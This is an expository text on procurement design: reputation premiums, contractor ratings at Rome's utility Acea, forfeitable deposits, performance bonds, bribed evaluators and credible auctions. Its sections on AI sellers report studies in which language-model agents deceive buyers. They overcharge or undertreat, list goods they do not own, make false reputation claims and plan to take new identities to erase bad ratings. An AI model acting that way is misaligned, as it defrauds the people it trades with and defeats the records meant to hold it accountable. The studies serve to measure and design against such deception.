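Suppose a buyer wants vendor A's standard product, which costs 80 to make and is worth 120 (in thousands of dollars), every round. A can save 30 a round by shipping the version that costs 50. If it does, the buyer notices after *T* rounds and never buys from A again. The price is 80 + *m*, where *m* is the premium over cost. A dollar of profit next round is worth *d* dollars today, because of interest and the chance that the buyer stops needing the product.

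An honest A earns *m* every round, which is worth *m*/(1 − *d*) today. If A cheats, it earns *m* + 30 for *T* rounds and then nothing, which is worth (*m* + 30)(1 − *d*^*T*)/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays at least as well when

m ≥ 30(1 − d^T)/d^T.

| Rounds before the buyer notices, *T* | Premium needed if *d* is 0.9 | Premium needed if *d* is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
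| 5 | 20.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 10.7 |

A buyer should pay at most 100 for the standard product, because it could instead gain 20 a round by openly buying the poor one, worth 70, for 50. With *d* at 0.9, relying on A's reputation is therefore worthwhile only if the buyer notices cheating within four rounds.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that when customers come back, a firm delivers what it promised only if its price is far enough above its recoverable costs that cheating would lose it more in future profits than it would gain.

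Strong price competition removes this premium. If two vendors identical to A compete in a second-score auction, the winner receives 80 and has no future profit to protect, so it ships the cheap version. The buyer could instead offer a fixed price of 84 and choose at random among vendors it has not caught cheating. The floor price discussed earlier gave the winner no reason to deliver good work, but here the threat of exclusion does. However, each vendor earns the premium less often when several share the work. With four equal vendors, the premium needed at *T* = 1 rises from 3.3 to 13.3, and with more than six it exceeds the 20 the buyer should be willing to pay.

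If anyone can enter the market, the premium attracts new firms. Klein and Leffler argued that this explains why firms spend on advertising and other assets they could not resell. For example, a vendor that spends 33 on building a brand needs about 3.3 a round to recover it, and loses the investment if customers leave. In a review of the literature on incomplete contracts, MacLeod concludes that how well repeat purchasing works depends heavily on the product, and that performance pay or better courts can often work better.

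### Last contracts and new names

If both sides know that a contract is the last one, A gains 30 by cheating and loses nothing. The buyer expects this, so the prospect of the last contract cannot keep A honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end date avoids this problem, but the premium rises quickly as an early end becomes more likely. If the buyer has an even chance of stopping after each round, *d* is at most 0.5 and the premium is at least 30, even if the buyer notices cheating after one round. A firm whose owner plans to retire or sell it may also care little about later contracts.

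A vendor can also return under a new name. If the buyer treats newcomers like everyone else, exclusion costs a cheating vendor only the price of a new name. To keep A honest, that price would have to be at least 33 if the buyer notices the cheating after one round, and at least 208 if it notices after five. Registering a company usually costs far less, and a new company can get a large contract, as PPE Medpro did.

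Buyers can make it expensive for a cheating vendor to return under a new name by making newcomers earn their trust. In a 1983 model by the economist Carl Shapiro, a new firm sells good products at a loss until customers trust it, then recovers the loss by charging a premium. A returning cheat would have to take the same loss again. But an honest newcomer without much cash may be unable to afford it, so the rule may also keep out good vendors.

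### Scoring past work at an Italian utility

Acea, the company that supplies electricity and water to Rome, tested this approach on the contractors that maintain its power grid. Its contracts had always included penalties, but it never enforced them because the Italian courts were too inefficient. In October 2007, after several fatal accidents, its engineers began recording on tablet computers whether each work site met 136 safety and quality requirements. They could check about 34 of them on a typical visit. To limit bribery, Acea drew the sites at random each week and drew each team of three engineers from a pool of about 12.

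On 20 December 2007 Acea told its contractors that it would turn these results into a rating, the weighted share of requirements that a firm had met over the previous 12 months. In future auctions the rating would count for 25 percent of the score and the price discount for 75 percent. Acea did not hold such an auction until 2010, but the contractors began to improve right after the announcement. Andreyanov and colleagues, the source of the earlier compliance figures, found that compliance rose from 25 percent to more than 80 percent before the rating had affected any award.

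The timing and pattern suggest that contractors were responding to the rating. Before the announcement, they were most likely to fail the requirements that later carried the highest weights, and afterward they were most likely to meet those requirements. The power supply also improved, even though contractors could have neglected anything not on the list. Blackouts, which none of the 136 requirements measured, became rarer and shorter than at other Italian utilities. Acea's water service, which did not use the ratings, showed no such improvement.

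Discounts rose by 6 to 7 percentage points after the announcement, although the theory suggests that the buyer should have had to pay more for better work. They probably rose because only firms with current contracts could earn a rating. Discounts fell back once most firms had good ratings, then rose again when Acea began to use the rating in auctions. Andreyanov and colleagues argue that prices did not clearly rise because some firms had low costs and others did better work, and scoring brought them into closer competition. They estimate that this cut the winner's profit by about 12 percent, or €1,100 per auction.

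Contractors objected strongly, and Acea's lawyers disagreed over whether European rules allowed a score to depend on the firm instead of its bid. Acea returned to price-only auctions in 2011, but compliance stayed near 90 percent until the data end in 2017. We cannot attribute all of the lasting improvement to the rating, because Acea's inspectors had gained the power to suspend work after a bad audit, and firms had already bought better equipment and formed better habits.

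Acea carried out nearly 9,000 audits on 634 contracts, or about 14 per contract. A contractor that cut corners could therefore expect its rating to fall within months. A buyer that reviews each contract once, at the end, would probably see a smaller effect.

### Does a record shut out newcomers?

Officials in Europe and the United States have worried that rewarding past work would favour established firms. Before 2014, European rules mostly kept buyers from considering a bidder's record. According to Todesco's *The Importance of Reputation in Public Contract Bids*, a 2014 directive lets buyers use that record to limit who may bid. In the United States, where agencies must consider past performance, several senators asked GAO to look into the effect on small firms. GAO's 2011 review of dozens of purchases found only one in which the bidders lacked a relevant record.

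*Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) tested the worry in a laboratory in Rome with 243 participants. Two established firms competed on price in three successive auctions. The winner of each then chose to supply either high quality at a cost of €2.00 or low quality at €1.50. Before the third auction, a newcomer that could make the low-quality product for €0.125 decided whether to enter or take a fixed payment of €1.

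In one version, past quality did not matter. In the other three, a firm that had just supplied high quality received double its bid if it won the next auction. Those three differed in whether a winning newcomer received its bid (as if it had a bad record), 1.5 times its bid, or double its bid.

| | High quality in first auction | High quality in last auction | Newcomer enters | Buyer's average payment |
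|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past quality ignored | 18% | 6% | 61% | €1.90 |
| Newcomer gets no bonus | 82% | 14% | 42% | €2.08 |
| Newcomer gets half the bonus | 77% | 17% | 69% | €1.98 |
| Newcomer gets the full bonus | 78% | 9% | 67% | €2.14 |

Rewarding past quality made firms about four times as likely to supply high quality in the first auction. Fewer newcomers entered when they received no bonus, although the drop was not statistically significant. Entry rose by 8 to 10 percentage points with a half or full bonus, after adjusting for learning over the session. The buyer paid about 4 percent more with the half bonus, but the difference could be due to chance.

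High quality almost disappeared in the last auction, as the theory predicts, because no later contract depended on it. The newcomer took part only in that auction, so it had no reason to supply good work. The experiment shows that a generous starting score attracts new firms, but it therefore cannot show whether the score also attracts cheats who return as newcomers.

Acea gave any firm with fewer than seven recent audits the average rating of the other bidders, so a poorly rated contractor could raise its rating by bidding under a new name. If the average were 90 percent, a contractor rated 50 percent would gain 40 points, which at Acea's weights is worth as much as a price cut of 13 percent of the reserve price. The same rule gives honest newcomers a fair chance. To tell them apart from renamed contractors, the buyer would have to check who owns and runs each new firm.

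### Official ratings

US government agencies already record about 120,000 evaluations of their contractors a year, generally for contracts above $250,000, according to the data company HigherGov. Officials rate up to seven areas, including quality, schedule and cost control, on a five-step scale from "unsatisfactory" to "exceptional".

Officials and contractors often both have reasons to favor inflated ratings. A low grade may lead to a dispute, while an inflated one suits both of them and harms only the next buyer. But the American ratings do not show simple grade inflation. Federal News Network reported figures from the company GovConRx showing that the number of "satisfactory" ratings rose steadily between 2014 and 2018, while "exceptional" ratings fell to a low. Officials have to justify any grade above "satisfactory", and collecting the evidence takes time.

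Giving almost all vendors the same middle grade may be as bad for the buyer as inflating grades. Vendors then gain little from excellent work and lose little from slightly worse work, and small differences in grades carry too much weight. Contractors told a lawyer writing for JD Supra that "satisfactory" is often not good enough to win, even though it means the government got what it asked for.

Errors in ratings also weaken the incentive to do good work, because a vendor may get a poor grade anyway. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017) described systemic problems in how Defense Department officials prepared reports on contractors. The law firm PilieroMazza, which represents contractors, complains that agencies can post an inaccurate account with little neutral oversight, and proposes independent reviews and a hold on disputed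 ratings. Acea avoided part of this problem by having its engineers pass or fail contractors on specific requirements, so a contractor could see exactly which ones it had failed.

### AI sellers that buyers can recognise

Reputation works only if sellers care about future sales and buyers punish cheating. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests whether AI agents do either. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers in a market for *credence goods*, which are services such as car repairs where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

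Each buyer had a serious or a minor problem, with equal chances, and only the seller could tell which. A thorough treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the minor one. A buyer could stay out of the market and earn 1.6. Otherwise it paid the seller whether or not the treatment worked, and gained 10 if it did. The game lasted 16 rounds. In some markets buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, but each buyer knew only its own experience. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment for a serious problem, alongside results from people who played nearly the same game in an earlier experiment.

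| Sellers | Buyers cannot recognise sellers | Buyers can recognise sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | nearly 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

The sellers' instructions mattered far more than whether buyers could recognise the sellers. This finding is little help to a buyer, who cannot write the instructions for a vendor's agent.

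The buyers' agents contributed to the problem by looking mostly at price, entering once it was low enough, and repeatedly returning to sellers that had cheated them. When sellers pursued their own payoff and buyers could recognise them, the four buyers earned 55 in total over the game, compared with the roughly 102 they would have earned by staying out.

Low prices also meant that an honest reputation earned sellers little. When sellers had no stated goal and buyers could recognise them, buyers paid about 4.6 on average. Honest treatment costs a seller 4 on average, so an honest seller would have made about 0.6 per customer, while cheating saved it 4 on every serious problem. Human buyers paid about 5.8.

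The agents also knew that the game would end after round 16, so the theory predicts that selfish sellers would cheat in every round. An open-ended market might give a better result. Legal liability worked in a separate one-round version. Sellers had to solve every problem and all the buyers took part, but sellers not told to be fair still overcharged them.

### BazaarBench

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a broader market, in which AI agents buy and sell second-hand goods for their users. The agents post listings, bargain, arrange delivery and rate one another. The simulator records what each agent owns and the condition of every item, so the researchers could compare sellers' claims with these records.

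Three markets ran for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents using a single model. In copies of each market, one of five models then took over the same 20 agents for another seven days. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. A second version added sales targets and deadlines, and a third told agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they did not have. The three markets, five models and three sets of instructions gave 45 runs.

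The main measure is the share of a seller's agreed deals that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller claimed. This share rose from 15.4 percent under ordinary instructions to 33.4 percent under adversarial ones.

| Model controlling the sellers | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit other traders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
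| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |

The models differ widely in how often they try to list goods they do not own, and a low count does not always mean that a model is careful. GPT-5.4-mini tried 22 times under ordinary instructions and 22 times when told to exploit others. GPT-5.5 tried eight times under ordinary instructions and only twice when told to exploit others. A buyer that judged vendors' agents only by their behaviour under ordinary instructions would have rated GPT-5.4 among the most reliable.

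Under ordinary instructions, most bad deals seem to have come from sellers promising one item to several buyers. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so agents had to keep track of their own promises. When agents were given sales targets, attempts to sell the same item more than once rose from 71 to 107, though nobody had told the agents to break a rule. A vendor's agent can therefore make false claims through carelessness or pressure, and a buyer would still want to record those claims.

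Dishonesty raised average earnings within the week from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of goods the sellers never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that inspections always reveal any problem and that buyers who inspect an item refuse a bad one. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under adversarial ones, so almost all the gain disappeared.

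The test lasted a week, which is too short for bad ratings to lose vendors much future business. The tested models also took over accounts with a month of trading history, much as a dishonest owner might buy a company with a good record. Agents made hundreds of claims about their own reputations that the platform's records did not support. In the three original markets, no other agent acted on any of these claims, which is mildly encouraging for buyers whose agents can look up the real record.

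### Faster records and cheaper names

The strongest argument for automating reputation is speed. If software checks every delivery and updates the record at once, a buyer that used to need five rounds to notice cheating might need one, which would cut the premium in the first example from 20.8 to 3.3. Sharing records among buyers can also speed up detection, because the first buyer to notice cheating can warn the rest. Sharing does not lower the premium by itself, though, because a vendor can cheat all its customers at once. Both methods work only for quality that somebody eventually observes.

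Software could also fill the gaps in official ratings by working directly from delivery dates, invoices and test results. A language model that writes ratings from an official's notes is less reliable, because the notes may be wrong or incomplete. The model should also not be given the vendor's previous rating, because a mistake in that rating could lower the next one.

Ratings from other buyers are easier to fake when the buyers are software. A vendor could set up a hundred agents to buy from it, confirm delivery and leave praise, paying little more than the platform's fees. Acea's ratings could not be faked this way because its own engineers wrote them. A platform that relies on customers' ratings could count only those from buyers with a verified legal identity, and give less weight to ratings from buyers that trade mostly with one vendor.

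The ease of starting again under a new name may be the more serious problem. An agent can open a new seller account, write a convincing company history and start bidding in minutes, so excluding a seller has little effect unless the record follows the people who own the firm. Checking ownership is practical for a large public contract, but may cost too much for the small purchases that companies are most willing to leave to AI agents. For those purchases, a buyer could ask any seller without a record to put up a deposit, so that each new name costs money from the start.

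## Warranties and forfeitable deposits

An offer to pay for failures costs a vendor more the worse its product is. Suppose a payroll vendor handles 60,000 payslips under a contract and offers the customer $50 for each wrong one. If it gets one payslip in 1,000 wrong, it expects to pay $3,000. If it gets one in 100 wrong, it expects to pay $30,000, which is as much as vendor B gained by lying. Economists call such an offer a *signal*, because it costs a good vendor much less than a bad one. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why job applicants invest in education.

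A warranty is worth little if the vendor can't pay what it owes. With a *forfeitable deposit*, the vendor gives money to a third party before starting work, gets it back if its claim holds up, and loses it if a judge finds the claim false. A shell company that could ignore a fine has to put up the money first, and a cheat that returns under a new name needs a new deposit for its next claim.

### How large the deposit must be

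Suppose the buyer believes a claim of 120 (in thousands of dollars) only if the vendor backs it with a deposit *D*. Vendor B can still make the claim and win. But as with a fine, lying is no longer profitable once *D* reaches B's gain of 30 divided by the chance that the buyer exposes the lie. An honest A gets its deposit back, so its only cost is having the money tied up. B needs no deposit to claim its true value of 70, because the buyer already assumes any product is worth at least that much.

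| Chance of exposing a lie | Deposit needed | A's cost for one year at 5% interest | A's cost for one year at 20% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| 25% | 120 | 6 | 24 |
| 10% | 300 | 15 | 60 |

A's best score is 20 higher than an honest B's, so A still wins if the deposit costs it less than 20. A vendor that can borrow at 5 percent can afford every deposit in the table. If A has to borrow at 20 percent, it loses the contract to B once the chance of exposure falls to 25 percent, and the buyer gets the worse product.

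Somebody also has to challenge the claim. A buyer that receives the forfeited deposit has a good reason to do so, but it may challenge honest vendors too. Suppose the deposit is 60 and the judge wrongly rules against an honest vendor 5 percent of the time. Challenging an honest vendor then earns the buyer 3 on average, so it would challenge every delivery unless each challenge cost more than 3. A fee much higher than that would deter buyers with a real but weak suspicion.

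A deposit may make a false claim more damaging if nobody challenges it because, as AEI's *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* points out, listeners may find a falsely guaranteed claim more credible until someone contests it. An AI judge could make challenges cheap, but if it relies on documents the vendor wrote, the vendor can sway it in the same ways it could sway an AI evaluator.

### Deposits in a market of AI agents

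Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested deposits in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. OpenAI's GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. In each round, a seller had $18 to spend on production and chose both the quality of each item and the quality to advertise. The platform set the prices.

| | Cost to make | Price | Worth to the buyer |
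|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

An honest seller earned $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller that advertised a low-quality item as high quality earned $6, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying.

In some markets, a seller could also back a high-quality claim with an $8 deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if the claim was false, so the seller lost $2 on the item instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge a share *x* of false claims, lying earns 6 − 8*x* dollars on average. This is less than the $4 earned by selling honestly when *x* is above one quarter. A buyer gains on average by challenging any claim that it thinks has more than a one-in-eight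 chance of being false.

The one-quarter threshold is based on profit per item, but a seller's budget is limited, and $18 pays for nine low-quality items or four high-quality ones. A high-quality item sold honestly earns $1 for each dollar spent on production, while a low-quality item sold as high-quality earns (6 − 8*x*)/2. For a seller that spends its whole budget, lying is therefore more profitable than honesty until buyers challenge about half of all false claims.

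Lei and colleagues ran each market five times, with and without deposits. In some runs they also posted a message to the sellers about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. The table gives averages per run.

| Message to sellers | False sales, ratings only | False sales, ratings and deposits | Buyers' total gain, ratings only | Buyers' total gain, ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
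| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Urgent debt | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Without any message, deposits also raised sellers' total profit from $1,234 to $1,625, because sellers made far more high-quality goods. Their honest high-quality sales rose from 216 to 365 per run.

No seller seems to have lost a deposit. Sellers earned exactly $6 on each false sale in the markets with deposits, and buyers' totals include no recovered deposits or challenge fees. The remaining liars probably sold without a deposit, though buyers may not have bothered to challenge them. Lei and colleagues point out that a rational liar would leave its claims unbacked in this market, because buyers bought everything on sale. If buyers refused any high-quality claim without a deposit, a liar would have to choose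 between no sale and a likely loss. A procurement buyer could do the same by giving unbacked claims no points.

During the price war, deposits made almost no difference to false sales. Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits work less well when pressure squeezes sellers' margins. But the platform's prices and the production costs never changed, so the sellers were reacting only to a message about margins. Even in markets with ratings alone, false sales were below 10 in the runs with a message and 45.8 in the runs without one, a bigger difference than deposits made. With only five runs per condition, it is hard to know how well the main result would hold up if the prompts changed.

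In the markets with ratings alone, Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers each round whether they would exploit five weaknesses of reputation systems. All of them said they would sell low quality in a final round. On average, 63 percent said they would take a new identity to erase bad ratings, 43 percent would cheat in the opening rounds before buyers had any ratings, 23 percent would cut prices to build up a good rating quickly, and 16 percent would cheat during the delay before new ratings appeared. Each question spelled out the dishonest option, which may have encouraged these answers, but sellers did reset their identities about 11 times per run. Lei and colleagues did not ask sellers in the markets with deposits these questions, but those sellers kept making high-quality goods through the last round, as one would expect when the penalty doesn't depend on future sales.

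GPT-4o is several generations old, and with ratings alone it lied in only 13 percent of sales, although lying was always the most profitable choice. A seller like the payoff-maximising GPT-5.1 in Erlei and Meub's markets would probably leave its false claims unbacked, so deposits would deter it only if buyers ignored unbacked claims.

### Deposits with human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, ran an online market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. They found that AI sellers deceived buyers and that claims backed by forfeitable deposits limited the deception. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper with the same number of participants, gives more detail and describes the sellers as bots with fixed strategies, such as always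 cheating or turning dishonest near the end. Its results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to deposits than of how AI sellers do.

Each buyer saw seven products a round for up to seven rounds, and every seller advertised high quality. Half the buyers saw only ratings, while the other half also saw which products had a deposit behind them. A product cost 10 without a deposit and 12 with one. If a claim proved false, the buyer collected the deposit of 8, and a perfect judge settled every dispute.

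| Seller with a neutral rating | Units sold per round | Average round of first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Market with ratings only | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| Market with deposits, seller posts one | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| Market with deposits, seller posts none | 0.19 | 6.6 |

Deposits helped the sellers that posted them, partly at the expense of those that did not. A new seller could prove itself much sooner with a deposit than by collecting ratings, but a new seller that could not afford one was worse off than it would have been without deposits. The working paper describes deposits as nearly twice as effective as ratings, but it is comparing a deposit with a single extra good rating, so about two good ratings would help a seller as much.

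Buyers did worse with deposits. They paid a 20 percent premium for backed products from the same budget, and total sales fell by 11.4 percent. Some also lost fees by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the deposit. The working paper reports fewer false claims in the market with deposits, but the difference had not been tested for statistical significance.

The deposit of 8 was also smaller than the working paper's own rule required. To make a caught liar lose money, the deposit must exceed the price minus the cost of the poor product, which is 12 − 2 = 10. A caught liar therefore still made a profit of 2. An honest seller with a deposit made 6, so honesty was the better choice when buyers challenged every false claim.

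Some evidence suggests that people also become more truthful when they can stake money on what they say. *Truth warrants*, a 2025 dissertation, found in three large studies that social media users shared better-quality news when they could voluntarily take financial responsibility for its accuracy. It is less clear that anyone can build a business selling such guarantees. Truth Seal Corp., founded in 2011 to do so, had shut down by early 2014, according to TruthSeal's *Truth Seal Corp. Obituary*.

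### Performance bonds

Construction uses a similar arrangement. Since 1894 the US government has required builders on federal projects to buy a *performance bond*, in which a company called a surety, usually part of an insurer, guarantees that the builder will do the work. If the builder fails, the surety must finish the job or compensate the government. As of 2025, the rule covered contracts above $150,000, according to *Exempt the Miller Act from periodic threshold increases* (2025), a brief from NASBP, the surety industry's trade association.

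Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018), in *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, explain how bonds affect which firms win contracts. Before issuing a bond, a surety examines the builder's finances, experience and existing workload. It then charges a premium, mostly between 0.5 and 3 percent of the contract price, which the builder normally adds to its bid. Riskier firms pay more, so they bid higher and win less often. But on a price of 80, the two ends of that range differ by only 2, far less than B's cost advantage of 30. To keep B from winning, a surety would have to refuse it a bond.

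Sureties also watch the work after the award, and the buyer and builder need the surety's consent to change the contract. That could limit cost overruns like those in Turin.

In October 2010, the US government raised the contract size above which federal construction projects need a bond, so some contracts stopped needing one while larger ones still did. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) used this change in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* to estimate the effect of bonds. Bonds improved performance on delays by 10.5 percent and on extra costs by 3.7 percent. After the cost of premiums, the savings were about 4 percent of the federal construction budget, and 16 percent on mid-size projects. Giuffrida and Rovigatti also found suggestive evidence that sureties, which issue the bonds, achieve this both by selecting better firms and by monitoring them.

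The 2018 study also looked at the government's own checks, such as cost certifications and production surveillance. Contracts exempt from these checks did better on both time and cost, although the difference was not significant in the more competent offices. The government's checks seem to have been less useful than scrutiny by a company that would have to pay for a failure.

Fewer than 1 percent of federal construction contractors default. Giuffrida and Rovigatti argue that the rate is low because sureties keep weak firms out, in reply to critics who take it as a sign that bonds are an unnecessary expense. Bonds probably protect buyers less against a false quality claim than against an unfinished building, because a surety guarantees only what the contract requires. If the contract does not turn the claim into a measurable obligation, the surety owes nothing when the claim proves false.

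### Vendors that cannot fund a deposit

A small construction firm with revenue of $1 million to $5 million may be able to get bonds only for single jobs of up to about $350,000, according to Construction Business Owner's *Level the playing field with the SBA's surety bond guarantee*. The sponsor of a bill on bonding told a U.S. House hearing that small firms seeking larger projects sometimes turn to disreputable sureties, whose bonds are worthless. The buyer therefore has to check the surety as well as the builder. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026), a law review article, notes a widespread belief that bonding rules unnecessarily limit bids from firms owned by women and minorities.

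But small firms benefit from some bonds too. Federal builders must also buy payment bonds, which guarantee that subcontractors and suppliers get paid. Many of these firms are small, and NASBP notes that they have no other payment protection because they cannot place a legal claim on public property. According to the Public Contracting Institute (2023), the rules have allowed cheaper alternatives, such as escrow accounts and letters of credit, for contracts between $35,000 and $150,000. The Small Business Administration also guarantees bonds for small contractors, which moves part of the risk to taxpayers.

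A buyer could instead hold back part of the price until it has checked the work. This has the same effect as a deposit, but the vendor still needs cash. If the buyer holds back 30 of the 100 it owes A, A has only 70 to cover costs of 80 while it waits. Better checking helps small vendors more, because it reduces the deposit they need. If the chance of exposing a lie rises from 25 percent to 100 percent, the deposit needed to deter B falls from 120 to 30. A vendor that borrows at 20 percent would then save 18 a year in interest, so the buyer and vendor together would be better off if the better checking added less than that to the cost of each contract.

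## E-procurement reforms and corruption on the buyer's side

A deposit deters a false claim only if whoever settles the dispute is honest. Whoever scores the bid, tests the delivery or writes the vendor's rating must be honest too. The designs so far have mostly assumed a buyer that follows its own rules, but governments buy through officials, and an official who takes bribes can give the contract to a vendor whose bid did not earn it. Governments have tried to limit this with *e-procurement* platforms, computer systems that carry notices, bids and awards, and some now want AI to score the bids as well.

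### A bribed evaluator

In *Competitive procurement with corruption*, Burguet and Che (2004) added a corrupt official to the scoring auction. Two firms each name a quality and a price, and each secretly offers the official a bribe. The official can overstate one firm's quality by up to *m*, and does so for the firm offering the larger bribe if the boost is enough to make it win. Only the winner pays its bribe. The limit *m* reflects how much an official can credibly exaggerate. For example, an official could plausibly say that one of the newest high-speed trains suits the country better than another, but could not rate a conventional train above them.

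The winner in this model delivers exactly the quality it bid, so the vendors' claims are true and only the official lies. Vendors A and B from the earlier example can offer the buyer scores of 40 and 20 at cost, where all figures are in thousands of dollars. If the official is honest, A wins at a price of 100 and the buyer keeps 20.

A little corruption helps the buyer. If *m* is 5, B can raise its score to 25 with a bribe, so A cuts its price to 95 to be sure of winning, and the buyer keeps 25. Once *m* exceeds a third of A's lead over B (6.7 here), A no longer finds it worthwhile to guarantee a win. If *m* is 10, A wins only 83 percent of the time, the official collects 10 on average, and the buyer keeps 12.2.

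A has lower costs for the quality it offers, but it can't simply outbid B in both price and bribes, because offers can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three offers promise the same quality at prices of 100, 107 and 114, with bribes of 0, 7 and 14, and the official can hide a price difference of up to 10. The second offer beats the first, and the third beats the second, because each has a larger bribe and a price within 10 of its rival's. But the first beats the third, because the official can't hide a price difference of 14. B can pick its bribe at random, so that A can be sure of winning only by asking a very low price. Asking 90 would guarantee A a profit of 10, but it earns 13.9 on average by asking more and sometimes losing.

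Burguet and Che then asked how the buyer should change its scoring rule. Giving quality less weight makes the inflated quality score that an official can sell less valuable. If quality counts for 80 percent of its worth, a boost of 10 in quality is worth only 8 in price. The buyer can also give the better firm a bonus, so that bribes cannot close the gap. The table applies their formulas to A and B when *m* is 10.

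| Buyer's scoring rule | A's chance of winning | Official's average bribe | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at full weight | 83% | 10 | 12.2 |
| Quality at 80 percent | 71% | 8 | 16.8 |
| Full weight, bonus of 10 for A | 100% | 0 | 20 |
| 80 percent, bonus of 14 for A | 100% | 0 | 24 |

The bonus works best, but the buyer can use it only if it already knows which firm is better, and a buyer that knew this would hardly need the official. Putting a lower weight on quality doesn't require that knowledge. In this example, A wins less often under the lower weight, but the buyer still gains because the price it pays includes less of the bribe. This reason for discounting quality is separate from Che's and applies even when the buyer knows every firm's costs.

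A buyer can't count on losing firms to report corruption. If *m* is more than about 1.24 times the better firm's lead, both firms earn more with a corrupt official than with an honest one, because bribery softens price competition. Burguet and Che mention an estimate that corruption raises the cost of European contracts by 10 to 45 percent. They also mention a claim by a judge in Italy's "clean hands" investigations that subways cost $227 million per kilometre in 1991 and $97 million after the arrests began. The estimate and the judge's figures are rough, and other things changed in Italy in those years.

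Officials can sell other favours too. In *Corruption and Competition in Procurement Auctions*, Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier (2005) studied an official who lets a firm revise its bid in exchange for a bribe. Firms add the expected bribe to their prices, but the chance to revise also helps them collude, which raises prices by far more than the bribe. In *Corruption and competition in procurement*, Celentani and Ganuza (2002) studied a bribed official who also checks the delivery and accepts lower quality than the firm announced. Tests, audits and penalties then no longer keep the vendor honest, and B can bribe the official, report 120 and deliver 70.

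### Whether vendors can trust the buyer

A buyer can also cheat for its own benefit. In a second-score auction, A should receive 100 because B, the runner-up, scored 20. But A sees only its own bid and its payment, so the buyer can claim that B scored 39 and pay A 81.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call this a deviation with an *innocent explanation*, because everything A can see is consistent with an honest buyer and a close rival. They call an auction *credible* if the buyer cannot gain from any such deviation. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) restates a result they proved, that no single-round sealed auction can be credible, reward truthful bids and earn the auctioneer as much as possible all at once.

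The first-score auction is credible because the winner receives the price it bid, so the buyer can't lower that price by inventing a rival's score. However, vendors shade their bids. In the other credible format, the buyer announces a rising score over many rounds, and vendors drop out when they can no longer meet it. The last vendor left wins at the score where its final rival quit. Vendors do best to stay in until they reach their true limit.

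The buyer can expect to earn less by bluffing here, because it doesn't know A's limit. Suppose it believes the limit is equally likely to be anything up to 40, and starts the clock at 20, the best minimum for that case. B quits at once, so A should win at 20. If the buyer pretends B is still in and continues to 30, A has an even chance of quitting first, so the bluff earns 15 on average instead of 20. With sealed bids, the buyer would already have read A's limit of 40 and could safely claim that B had bid 39.

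Sano and Tsuruoka's model favoured the second-score auction when evaluators make random errors, but the choice of format also depends on whether the buyer can be trusted. Vendors who expect the buyer to invent a runner-up also expect the winner to receive roughly what it bid, so they shade their bids as they would in a first-score auction. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) found a milder effect in a laboratory experiment. People playing the seller could break the rules unnoticed, yet the auctions did not turn into first-price auctions as the theory predicts, probably because many sellers disliked breaking rules. A buyer's agent told to minimise cost may not share that reluctance. In Erlei and Meub's market, agents told to maximise their own payoff cheated every time.

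### Sealed bids that nobody can alter

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) describes a two-round auction designed by Ferreira and Weinberg. In the first round, each bidder posts a deposit and sends a *commitment*, a string computed from its bid. Nobody can work out the bid from the string, and the bidder cannot later produce a different bid that matches it. In the second round, bidders reveal their bids, and anyone who refuses loses its deposit to the winner.

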